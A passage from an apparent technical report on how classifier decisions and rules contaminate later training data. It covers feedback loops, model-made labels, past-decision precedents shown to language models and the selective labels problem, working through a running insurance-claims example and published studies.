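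The expiry date makes the rule's owner decide whether it is still needed. When the date arrives, the software should alert the owner and keep the rule running until the owner decides. Otherwise the insurer might return bicycle claims on 1 January to a classifier that still applies the old terms. Anybody who later edits the rules can run the test cases to check whether bicycle claims still go where they should.

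An older method, ripple-down rules, keeps the test cases with the rules. Compton and Jansen developed it in the 1980s from their experience of maintaining an expert system, a program that applied rules written by specialists. When the system gives a wrong answer, an expert adds an exception to the rule that produced it, rather than editing the rule, and the system stores the case that prompted the change. The exception applies only where the old rule would have given its answer, so it can't affect any other part of the system.

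For example, the insurer's rule sends all bicycle thefts to reviewers. A reviewer notices that thefts from a locked garage never involve the new clause, and adds an exception that returns them to the usual process. The exception can't change how the insurer handles roofs or phones. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) adopted the method for a system that analyses questions, because the ad hoc rules in earlier systems were hard to keep consistent. The drawback is that an exception that belongs under two rules may have to be written twice.

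Rules remain in use alongside newer models, as in the waybill system that *Trace2Policy* describes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) combines rules, a simple text classifier and human labelling in one pipeline.

### How rules affect the training data

When a rule decides a case and the classifier doesn't score it, there is no record of how the classifier would have done. Suppose the insurer's software computes a score only if no rule applies. The log then contains no scores for bicycle claims after 1 July, so in December nobody can tell whether the classifier has learned the new terms. The software should compute and record a score for every claim, including those that a rule decides.

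Rules can also lower the classifier's measured error rate without improving the classifier. If the insurer uses a rule to handle its most difficult claims, the error rate on the remaining claims falls. A fair comparison between two quarters has to use only the types of claims that the classifier handled in both.

The labels that rules produce need more care than the missing scores. The bicycle rule sends claims to people, so the log gains human labels, but other rules decide claims automatically. Suppose an insurer has long excluded water damage to phones, and a rule refuses these claims. On 1 October the insurer starts to cover water damage, and somebody deletes the rule. The log still holds 4,000 such claims from the past year, all labelled "invalid". The next classifier trains on them and learns that water damage makes a claim invalid. Nobody can find this learned pattern in a list of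 rules or switch it off. Reviewers then see "invalid" proposed for claims that the insurer now covers, and some reviewers will accept it.

To prevent this, the log should record the rule and its version whenever a rule decides a case. When the insurer changes or deletes the rule, engineers can find the labels it made and drop or correct them before the next retrain. Rule-made labels can be useful if people check them first; otherwise the classifier learns the rule's errors too. Chimera's analysts would write a rule for motor oil, apply it to a batch of products, remove the mistakes, and add the rest to the training data.

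### Testing whether a rule can retire

The insurer can find out whether it still needs a rule by running the classifier on the rule's cases while still applying the rule. Nobody who handles a case sees the classifier's score. Feedzai tests new models this way and calls it shadow scoring. Its software sends each transaction to one live model and any number of shadow models, whose scores it stores for later study.

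Suppose the insurer retrains at the end of September on its first three months of bicycle claims under the new terms. From October to December, the new model scores 2,000 bicycle claims while reviewers decide them without seeing its scores. It gives 1,200 of them a score of at least 0.90 for "valid", and reviewers find 36 of these (3%) invalid, which is close to the error rate for other automatic payments.

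But 30 of the 36 errors are among the 200 claims that scored between 0.90 and 0.95. The error rate in that range is 15%, so automatic payment costs $15 a claim. The insurer could retire the rule and set a threshold of 0.95 for bicycles, or keep the rule for another quarter and retrain. The higher threshold is safer because, with only 200 claims, the true error rate could be from about 10% to 20%.

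This test works because people decided the bicycle claims. If a rule decides claims on its own, as the water-damage rule did, the only labels in the log are the rule's. Comparing the classifier's decisions with those labels would show whether it has learned to imitate the rule, which it almost certainly has if it was trained on them. The insurer would have to leave the rule's labels out of the training set and ask people to judge a sample of the cases.

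Rules that rarely apply are difficult to test. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues give the example of a rule that puts Christmas trees under holiday decorations, at a shop that sells only a few trees. A general test set may contain no Christmas trees, and paying people to check a separate sample for each of tens of thousands of rules would cost too much. Walmart could check the rules as a group, but it would not learn which ones had failed.

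To be 95% confident that the classifier is at least 90% accurate on a rule's cases, the insurer needs to see 29 correct answers in a row. If the classifier were right only 90% of the time, it would still get 28 in a row right about 5.2% of the time, and 29 in a row about 4.7% of the time. A rule that applies to ten claims a year would take almost three years to produce 29 cases. Removing such a rule saves little money and keeping it does little harm, so its owner might reasonably renew it each year for as long as the reason for it still holds.

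## What happens when the model's own answers become training labels?

A classifier's decisions can change the data that later models learn from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on such feedback loops and sorts the loops by what the decision changes.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
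| Sampling | Who appears as a case | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
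| ML model | The data for training or testing the next model | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |

An insurer that records its classifier's answers as labels creates what Pagan and colleagues call an "ML model" loop. Their own examples concern which cases get a label, whereas the insurer's log has a label for every claim, most of them supplied by the classifier.

### How the classifier's answers enter the log

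Software agents can also put the classifier's answers into the log, as can the 80,000 automatic payments and the reviewers who accept proposed labels too readily. Suppose the insurer uses an agent to check documents and close claims, and the agent reads the classifier's proposed label before it acts. The log then shows the classifier and the agent agreeing on a claim, although the agent may only have repeated the classifier's answer. Keeping only "confirmed" entries for training would not remove this claim, because the agreement would count as confirmation.

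Training on these labels would also raise the scores. If the log records every claim that scored 0.92 as valid, although 8% of them are not, the next model would learn to score such claims closer to 1. Similar claims that used to score just below 0.90 might then cross the threshold, and reviewers would stop seeing them.

### How far can the errors build up?

The following calculation is this report's own simplification, not a published result. Suppose the insurer trains each new model only on the latest quarter's log. Let e be the current model's error rate, a the share of labels that come from the model, and h the error rate of human labels. Let d be the error that each training adds, since no model reproduces its training labels perfectly. Then

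next e = a·e + (1 − a)h + d.

The next model inherits the current model's errors through the share a and the reviewers' errors through the rest, then adds d. The error rate stops changing when the next e equals the current one, which happens at

e = h + d/(1 − a).

The table uses h = 0.02 and d = 0.01, and starts from a model that was trained only on human labels and has a 3% error rate.

| Share of model-made labels | After 4 retrains | After 8 retrains | Long run |
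|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 5.4% | 6.3% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 6.1% | 8.1% | 12% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 11.0% | No limit |

The insurer's automatic payments alone make a equal to 0.8. If half of the reviewers' 20,000 labels only repeat the classifier's proposal, a is 0.9, and the long-run error rises from 7% to 12%. When most labels come from the model, a modest number of independent human labels therefore reduces the long-run error substantially.

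The insurer might not notice the rise. On these assumptions, each new model reproduces the log's labels with about 1% error. If the insurer tests the model on log entries held back from training, it will look 99% accurate every quarter.

The calculation assumes that the next model copies every wrong label, which is reasonable for consistent mistakes but not for random ones, since those partly cancel out in training. It also applies the classifier's overall error rate to model-made labels, although the insurer automates only the claims on which the classifier is confident and probably more accurate. Both assumptions make the estimated error too high. But the calculation also ignores drift. After the bicycle clause takes effect, the old classifier would keep labelling newly excluded claims as valid, and the error would jump at once. The calculation also leaves out older training data and any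 errors that investigators correct later. The percentages show how quickly the factor 1/(1 − a) grows as human labels become scarce, but they are not forecasts.

### A limit on how far bias can grow

The same factor appears in a theorem from Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* (2022). They start by training a model on human-labelled examples. In each round, they add m new examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the current model, keep all the earlier data, and train a new model on everything. They track a summary of the model's predictions, such as the share of claims it labels valid, and define bias as the gap between this summary and its true value.

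Suppose that training never moves the share by more than δ from its value in the training data. If 90% of the training labels are "valid" and δ is 0.01, the model labels between 89% and 91% of such claims valid. The theorem says that the bias then never exceeds

((m + k)/m) × δ,

however many rounds take place.

This matches the long-run formula above. The share of new labels that come from the model is a = k/(m + k), so 1/(1 − a) = (m + k)/m. With four model-made labels for every human one, both factors equal 5. Taori and Hashimoto keep the old data, which the simple calculation discards. If δ stays constant, keeping it slows the approach to the limit but does not change the limit.

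The theorem holds only if the bound δ applies to any way of labelling the same kind of inputs and does not grow with the training set. The inputs and the human labels must also keep coming from the same distributions, which rules out drift. Even then, the theorem limits only the bias in the overall share. A model that wrongly approves 100 claims and wrongly refuses 100 others makes 200 errors, but the share of claims it labels valid is still correct.

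Taori and Hashimoto tested the theorem on artificial images of ten kinds of object and animal. Half of the images showed dogs. They began with 50,000 images and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The share of images that the model called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50%. Overall accuracy still improved, by 1.6% in the first case and 2.4% in the second, because the training set had grown tenfold. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would therefore have missed the shift towards dogs.

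The bias grew more when each model trained on a random 50,000 of the images collected so far. Models normally get better at reproducing the proportions in their training set as they get more data, but a training set of fixed size doesn't provide that benefit. The insurer's quarterly log also stays roughly the same size.

The results were much worse in a second experiment, in which the model described photographs, including whether the person shown was male or female. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which about 70% of the people in the data were female. The first model labelled 90% of them female before any feedback. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model made 80% of the labels and 95% when it made 50%. For activities with mostly male subjects, the predictions became more male. In this experiment δ was about 0.2, so the theorem's upper bound on the share exceeded 100%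 and gave no protection. Most of the exaggeration came from the first training, and feedback added to it.

This overshoot happens because a classifier usually gives the most probable label. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures of women in hospitals, where nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model is most accurate if it answers "nurse" every time, but this raises the share labeled "nurse" from two-thirds to 100%. A model that answered "nurse" for a random two-thirds of the pictures would preserve the share but make more mistakes.

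An insurer can't sensibly pay a random 92% of a group of identical claims, but it could record the score of 0.92 as the training target instead of the label "valid". This would avoid turning a probable answer into a certain one, but it would add no new evidence about those claims.

### Simulations with hospital records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The models predicted which patients would die (about 10% did). In the paper's scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors believe it and give only palliative care, and the patient dies, so the prediction changes the outcome and not just the record of it. The simulation represents this by switching the patient's label from "survived" to "died", and it never changes a label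 after a wrong prediction of survival. Switching the label can equally represent any wrong answer that somebody accepts and the log records as true.

Adam and colleagues set the threshold so that the first model had a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it wrongly predicted death for one in five survivors. In the worst case, where doctors followed every prediction, a logistic regression model's false positive rate kept rising with repeated updates while its AUROC stayed stable. The scores had risen together, so the ranking of patients, which AUROC measures, hardly changed, but more survivors' scores passed the threshold that doctors acted on.

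Resetting the threshold after every update did not stop the false positive rate from rising, though leaving the threshold alone made the problem worse. The team chose each new threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% on all the data so far. But many survivors whom earlier models had misclassified were now labeled "died", so they no longer counted as false positives. The rate was therefore 20% on the corrupted records while it climbed on clean test data.

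The damage sometimes shows up in AUROC. In another test, the team updated random forests, which combine many decision trees, every year from 1998 to 2019. Without the feedback loop, the updated model did much better than one left unchanged since 1997, but with the loop it did worse. In such a case, retraining to correct drift would be worse than leaving the classifier alone.

Adam and colleagues also compared ways of updating a logistic regression model. False positives rose fastest with an online update, which makes a single small adjustment using only the newest data. Refitting the model on all the data, including the clean records from before release, led to one of the slowest rises. A single small adjustment using all the data did about as well, while a full refit on only the past year's data was one of the worst methods. The most important factor was whether the clean records stayed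 in the training set.

Adam and colleagues note that earlier work on the same hospital recommended refitting on the past year's data, because models refitted this way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. But an organisation that discards old data to keep up with such drift also discards labels that its classifier never influenced.

The amount of clean data made a large difference in a separate test. With 100 original examples, a model's false positive rate rose from 5% to 25% after 40 new cases, but with 1,000 original examples it was still 5% after 440 new cases.

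False positives rose more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. The doctors' own error rate made little difference, at least between 1% and 20%, because the model's error rate mattered much more.

### Thresholds, model size and update frequency

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used the same hospital's records and two other datasets to study which choices speed up the feedback loop. The study assumed full automation, so every false positive became a label.

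The choice of threshold had a lasting effect. The threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score had a rate of 9%, and models that used it ranked patients better on average after 2002. For the largest neural network, this second threshold even ended with the better F1 score. An insurer that sets its threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a wrong payment overlooks the wrong label that each wrong payment adds to the log. The best threshold is therefore somewhat higher than this comparison suggests.

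At a false positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it had the capacity to learn the wrong labels in detail. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. Without the feedback loop, the large network was the better model once it had enough data. Standard methods for limiting overfitting substantially reduced the damage.

Frequent small updates did significantly more harm than a few large ones when training used a sliding window, which discards old data, but not when the training set kept growing. A quarterly schedule is therefore riskier for an insurer that trains only on its latest data than for one that keeps its early human labels.

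Correcting errors at random helped more than Adam and colleagues expected. They compared a model with a 10% false positive rate to one with a 20% rate, where each error had a 50% chance of being corrected before it became a label. Both models added about the same number of wrong labels to the first update, but the second deteriorated less. A stricter threshold removes only errors near the threshold, while random correction also reaches the errors on which the model is most confident. This favours checking a random sample of all automatic cases, though halving the wrong labels this way would mean checking half of the cases.

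All these results come from simulations with an extremely high error rate. When 90% of patients survive, a false positive rate of 20% corrupts about 18% of new labels. The insurer's 1,600 wrong payments corrupt only 1.6% of its labels, so errors would probably build up much more slowly. Evidence from systems in use is scarce. Adam and colleagues cite Malik, who analysed the house-price model run by Zillow, a property website, and found that it amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after it had overestimated them.

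### Removing the model's labels

Adam and colleagues found that the most effective remedy in both hospital studies was a crude one, dropping every new case for which the model had predicted death, whether or not the prediction was right. In the 2020 study, this came closest to an ideal method based on knowing exactly which labels were false. Randomly dropping enough "died" labels to bring the death rate back to its earlier level worked nearly as well. Dropping the positive cases on which the model was least confident worked less well than dropping positive cases at random.

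Only a minority of the hospital's predictions were of death, but the crude remedy would require the insurer to leave out all 80,000 automatic payments. The insurer would then be training only on reviewed claims, with the problem described earlier, unless people judged a random sample of the automatic payments.

Identifying individual wrong labels would waste less data, but it is difficult. In the 2022 study, three methods found randomly flipped labels in a set of income records better than chance, but had more trouble with labels a model had flipped. On a set of credit records, none of them found the model's errors better than chance.

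*Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (Doak, Smith and Ingram, 2020), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, offers an explanation for why a second model may not catch a classifier's mistakes. Many correction methods assume that wrong labels are unrelated to the inputs, but a classifier makes similar mistakes on similar cases. A second model trained on the same inputs and labels tends to give the same answers, so it finds nothing to correct. Doak and colleagues suggest giving the correcting model different information. For example, the insurer could check receipts with the shops that issued them, as long as the classifier never sees the replies.

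Tracking model-made labels from the start is easier than finding them later. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers put a hidden mark in machine-translated text so they could avoid training their translation system on its own output. The insurer can track model-made labels with its log, which records who or what acted on each claim.

Adam and colleagues also propose a warning sign for teams that lack such a record. They compare the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted before its release with the share it predicted afterward. If that share suddenly rises once doctors can see the predictions, the model's answers may be turning into labels. An insurer could likewise suspect this if its classifier's measured accuracy improved just after release.

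### When self-labelling helps

Some engineers deliberately train a model on its own answers, a method called self-training. They first train the model on a small set of human labels and then have it label more cases, usually the ones it is most confident about. Then they train it again on both sets of labels.

Doak and colleagues tested self-training on 4,000 satellite images, a quarter of which contained ships. When people had labelled only 5–10% of the images, self-training raised accuracy by about 10%. The benefit shrank as the number of human labels grew. In a simpler test with artificial points that formed two curved bands, the model needed only 20 labels to learn the shape of each band, because most neighbouring points belonged to the same band. A less lucky choice of those 20 lowered accuracy by about 15%.

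Self-training helps when human labels are scarce, similar cases usually share a label, and the first labels cover every important kind of case. It also needs the relation between inputs and labels to stay stable. Doak and colleagues did not test drift, and they removed images of partial ships from one experiment because they considered those images drift.

An insurer that launches a new product with a few hundred labelled claims might meet these conditions. Its main classifier does not, because reviewers already supply 20,000 labels a quarter and policy terms change. After 1 July, the old classifier may still be confident about bicycles stolen outdoors, so keeping only its most confident answers would not remove the wrong ones.

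### Past decisions in a language model's prompt

A wrong label can also influence new decisions without retraining. Some organisations give a language model their written policy, the new request and a few similar past cases with their recorded decisions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how much those decisions affect the model's answer.

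In one example, a customer asks Steam, an online games shop, for a refund nine days after buying a game. The customer has played for three hours, over the two-hour limit for an automatic refund, but an update has removed a feature the shop advertised. The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was given three similar past requests. When the record showed that the shop had denied them, the model denied the new request in all six attempts. When Yao and colleagues changed only those three decisions to "approve", it approved the new request all six times.

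They repeated the test on 65 requests under nine real policies, in paraphrased form, choosing requests on which the model was undecided. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). For a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate rose by 32.7 points.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside strong ones. As a result, the model approved fewer requests next to rightly approved cases (44%) than when it saw no past cases (55%).

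The effect of recorded decisions depended on how closely the past cases resembled the new request. The past cases were near-copies of the new request, with a few details changed. When they were instead near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, and the interval reached zero. For requests outside the undecided group, the corresponding effect was about 4 points. A wrong entry is therefore most dangerous when a new request is borderline and closely resembles it.

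Yao and colleagues then put errors into a store of past cases. When they reversed a quarter of the decisions at random, the model's new decisions shifted by a net 18.3 points in the direction of the errors. When the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest, the shift was 40.2 points. Having a language model decide each past case again from its facts, and showing the new answer instead of the stored one, reduced the shift to 9.8 points or less, but they had not originally planned that comparison. On the measure they had planned, this method achieved an estimated 31–50% reduction, short of the 70% target, because the language model deciding the cases again made errors of its own.

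The study tested single decisions. A working system may store each new decision and show it to the model when a similar request arrives, so one wrong entry could lead to others. Deleting that entry would stop its direct influence at once, which is an advantage over a wrong label that a model has already learned. But decisions the model made after seeing the entry would remain in the store. To find them, the organisation needs a log of which past cases the model saw for each decision.

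## What happens when the decision determines which outcomes are seen?

Some decisions leave a case with no true label. When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so its case log contains true labels only for the applicants it accepted. Researchers call these selective labels.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had made every decision in the company's data. When a model would have refused an applicant whom an officer had accepted, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. It had no such record for applicants the officers had refused, so it could not check whether the model was right to accept any of them. The company could therefore use the data to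 learn where to lend more strictly, but not whether it could safely lend to more people.

The insurer has a similar gap for the 80,000 claims it pays automatically, since fraud in an unexamined claim rarely comes to light. The insurer logs these claims as "valid", whereas a bank leaves the outcome blank for refused applicants, so the insurer's engineers have to recognise that the labels are missing before they can address the problem.

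### Verification bias and reject inference

Medical researchers studied the problem decades ago under the name verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in 5.

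Among the people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But these figures include most of the people with abnormal scans and few of those with normal ones. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, cancer is equally common in those with and without a biopsy. On that assumption, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%.

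Researchers often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had this bias without their authors recognising it.

Reject inference is lenders' term for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders need these estimates because a credit model has to score everyone who applies, not only the kinds of people the bank already accepts. In a common version, a form of self-training, a model built on accepted applicants labels the refused ones, so it adds no evidence about them.

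*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its present name. The paper is about comparing predictive models with human decision-makers, such as judges who set bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may also rely on something that no dataset records, such as the defendant's behavior in the courtroom.

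### When weighting can fill the gap

Let D = 1 mean that a case has an observed label. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a model trained on labelled cases estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), while the organisation wants P(Y | X). Weighting can correct the difference under two conditions:

- Among cases with the same recorded inputs, the chance of getting a label does not depend on what the label is.
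- Every kind of case has some chance of getting a label, so P(D = 1 | X) is never zero.

An engineer then counts each labelled case 1/P(D = 1 | X) times. The biopsy correction does the same, counting each biopsied person with a normal scan ten times because only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that under slightly stricter versions of these conditions, the data determine how accurate and how fair an algorithm can be. Without them, the data may give only a range.

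Weights become unreliable when the chance of a label is small. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the biopsies had found cancer in two of the 40 people with normal scans, and 87% if they had found it in one. Cronin and Vickers also simulated 2,000 screening studies of 5,000 people each, in which 10% of people had their diagnosis checked. The true AUROC was 0.750, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. A study of 100 people with complete labels would have been about as precise.

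A hard threshold violates the second condition. A claim that scores 0.90 or more has no chance of getting a human label, so its weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The first condition still holds, because the score depends only on recorded inputs.

Earlier versions of the classifier may help a little. A claim that scores 0.91 today might have scored 0.88 two versions ago, so reviewers may have judged some claims like it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) calculates weights from all of a lender's past policies together, so an applicant needs a chance of acceptance under only one of them. This method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same, which would not be true of bicycle claims after 1 July.

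The first condition fails when decisions depend on unrecorded facts. Suppose the insurer's fraud investigators receive tip-offs that nobody enters in the log. Out of 10,000 ordinary-looking claims, they open 50 after tip-offs and find 45 frauds. They open another ten at random and find none. They also open a random half of the 1,000 odd-looking claims.

| Type of claim | Claims | True fraud rate | Opened | Fraud rate among those opened |
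|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 10,000 | 1% | 60 | 75% |
| Odd-looking | 1,000 | 10% | 500 | 10% |

A model trained on the opened claims would learn that ordinary-looking claims are the riskier kind. Weighting by how the claim looks does not help, because each opened ordinary claim would count as about 167 claims, and three-quarters of the opened ordinary claims would still be fraudulent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden reasons for selection makes both the predictions and their evaluation misleading. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether hidden reasons exist.

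### A counterexample in which nothing changes

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use a small example to show how far retraining on accepted applicants can go wrong. Every applicant would repay. Each has one input, x, which is −1 for nine tenths of applicants and 1 for the rest. The model has one parameter, θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B. It estimates the probability of repayment as

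σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)),

and the bank accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

Training minimises the log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. If the bank could see the outcome for every applicant, the average loss would be

0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of the loss is σ(θ) − 0.1. Because σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for any permitted θ, the slope is always positive, and the loss is smallest at θ = 0. The model then gives everyone a score of 0.5, and the bank accepts them all.

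Now suppose the bank starts with any θ above 0. It accepts only the applicants with x = 1, and all of them repay. The loss on these applicants is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining sets θ to its maximum, B. If B is 5, the model gives applicants with x = −1 a 0.7% chance of repaying, although they all would. Retraining again gives the same result. The bank sees no sign of trouble, because the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and they all do.

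This example has no drift, and applicants do not respond to the model, but the model is deliberately crude. It has no constant term, so it cannot give everyone a high score, and even with complete data the best it can do is 0.5. Valdrighi and colleagues use it to prove that the error from one retrain can be as large as the permitted range of θ. A more flexible model might do better or worse on the refused applicants, depending on how it extrapolates.

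### Planning for the worst case

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose uses the inputs of refused applicants, which the bank does have. For accepted applicants, training uses the ordinary loss. For each refused applicant, the bank supplies a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of repayment. If the loss is ℓ₁ when the applicant repays and ℓ₀ when they don't, and the true probability of repayment is p, the expected loss is

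ℓ₀ + p(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

This is a straight line in p, so its highest value between the limits is at either l or u. The method replaces the unknown loss with a smooth function that is always above that value:

ℓ₀ + ln(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)), where Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀.

Suppose the bank in the counterexample knows nothing about refused applicants, so l = 0 and u = 1. Minimising the new loss gives θ = ln(10/9), or about 0.105, instead of the maximum. The refused applicants now score 47%, much closer to the 50% they would get with complete data. But θ is still above 0, so the bank refuses all of them and gets no labels. If the bank had good reason to believe that at least 12% of them would repay, the same calculation would give θ = 0, and the bank would accept everyone.

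Valdrighi and colleagues prove a limit on how far one retrain with this loss can land from the model that complete labels would give. For logistic regression, the limit is a constant times the average of u − l, counting accepted applicants as zero. The limit therefore shrinks as the bank refuses fewer people or knows more about those it refuses. Over many retrains, the model stays within a fixed distance of the point that retraining on complete labels would reach, though the model may never stop changing.

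The proof assumes that the limits contain the true probability, that the population responds only mildly to the model, and that the loss is strongly convex, which is true of regularised logistic regression but generally not of neural networks. It does not account for sampling error.

The method gets limits narrower than 0 and 1 by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. The insurer could reason the same way about its unreviewed claims. Suppose reviewers find 88% of the proposed labels right at a score of 0.89, and experts are sure that this share changes by at most two percentage points for each 0.01 of score. Then between 84% and 92% of the labels must be right at a score of 0.91, and between 68% and 100% at 0.99. Most automatic payments score close to 1, where the limits are widest.

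One test of the method simulated a lending market based on real credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 people applied, and the bank accepted those it estimated were at least 50% likely to repay. It then retrained a logistic regression model, with a penalty for scoring Black and white applicants differently. By the end, the average limits for refused applicants were about 0.16 and 0.24.

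The worst-case method stayed closer to a model with access to all the labels than any other method without that access. A model trained only on accepted applicants ended further from the fully labelled model, and adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with predicted labels, diverged. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that the hard threshold violated the estimator's assumptions.

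These results depend on the fastest rate at which the probability of repayment could change between similar applicants. The team supplied this rate to the method, but a real bank would not know it. When they overstated the rate by half, the distance from the model with complete labels rose from 0.212 to 0.282. When they understated it by half, the distance fell to 0.159, but the limits could then be wrong and the guarantee no longer applied. The average loss was 0.336 each time, so a moderate error in the rate did little practical harm in this simulation.

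A bank cannot estimate the rate from accepted applicants alone, because repayment might drop sharply just below the threshold. The team also tried estimating it from applicants accepted at random. The true value was 0.15, and the estimates averaged 0.457 with 200 applicants and 0.207 with 10,000. Overestimating the rate is safe but widens the limits. A bank that accepts enough people at random to estimate the rate well also gets true labels for the kinds of applicant it normally refuses, so it needs the limits less.

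### Filling in the missing labels

Imputation means giving each unlabelled case a guessed label. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose taking the guess from human experts when the experts nearly always agree. They train a model to predict the human decision, then treat the experts' judgement as the true label in cases where the predicted chance of a decision that reveals the outcome is below 5%.

One study used calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the model predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home within two years. The data show that outcome only for investigated calls, so the study added staff judgements as labels for calls that staff would almost certainly dismiss. The added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few such calls. In a partly artificial version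 of the data with many such calls, a model trained only on investigated calls performed very poorly at some thresholds. This fault appeared only when the test set included the dismissed calls, with staff judgements as their labels.

Such a test depends on the experts being right. If they all share a misconception, imputation adds it to the training data. The insurer also has no expert judgement to use for its automatic payments, because no person decided them.

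When a model guesses whether refused applicants would have repaid, its errors carry over into any average that includes those guesses. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that the error in a group's estimated repayment rate equals the share of the group refused times the average error of the guesses. Suppose the guesses are ten percentage points too high for both groups. If the lender refuses 40% of one group and 10% of the other, the first group's estimated repayment rate will be four points too high and the second's one point too high. This three-point difference, which comes from the lender's own refusals, could create a false gap between the groups or hide a real one. The lender cannot measure the error directly because that would require the missing labels.

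### Comparing decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to avoid guessing the unseen outcomes. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The lenient officer approves 900, of whom 90 default, and the strict one approves 700, of whom 50 default. An analyst ranks the lenient officer's 900 borrowers by the model's risk estimate and removes the riskiest 200. If 35 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

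The method, called contraction, works even if both officers relied on facts that nobody recorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. It requires cases to be randomly assigned to officers who differ in leniency, and it cannot assess a model that would approve more people than the most lenient officer. It can evaluate a model but cannot train one. It cannot be used for the insurer's automatic payments, because no reviewer has examined any of them.

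Another approach, partial identification, gives a range of answers when the data may not support a single one. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the range by combining data from two groups of decision-makers. Suppose a model would accept 700 of every 1,000 applicants, and a lender randomly assigns applicants to officers who follow either a strict or a permissive rulebook.

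| Officers' rulebook | Repaid, of the model's 700 | Defaulted | Refused, so unknown | Possible defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 550 | 10 | 140 | 10–150 |
| Permissive | 530 | 90 | 80 | 90–170 |

Because the lender assigned applicants at random, both ranges should hold for the same population, apart from chance. The model's 700 borrowers would therefore include between 90 and 150 defaulters. The earlier method of Lakkaraju and colleagues would use only the range from the permissive officers, which is wider.

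A range can be enough to make a decision. If the lender can absorb 160 defaults, it can adopt the model without knowing the exact number. Liu and colleagues consider the case where the data rule out an existing algorithm as one of the best available. They show that, for some measures of accuracy and fairness, they can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both of the groups compared and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be. The insurer's range is far too wide without any assumptions, because anything from almost none to almost all of its automatic payments could be wrong.

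### Heart disease that doctors did not test for

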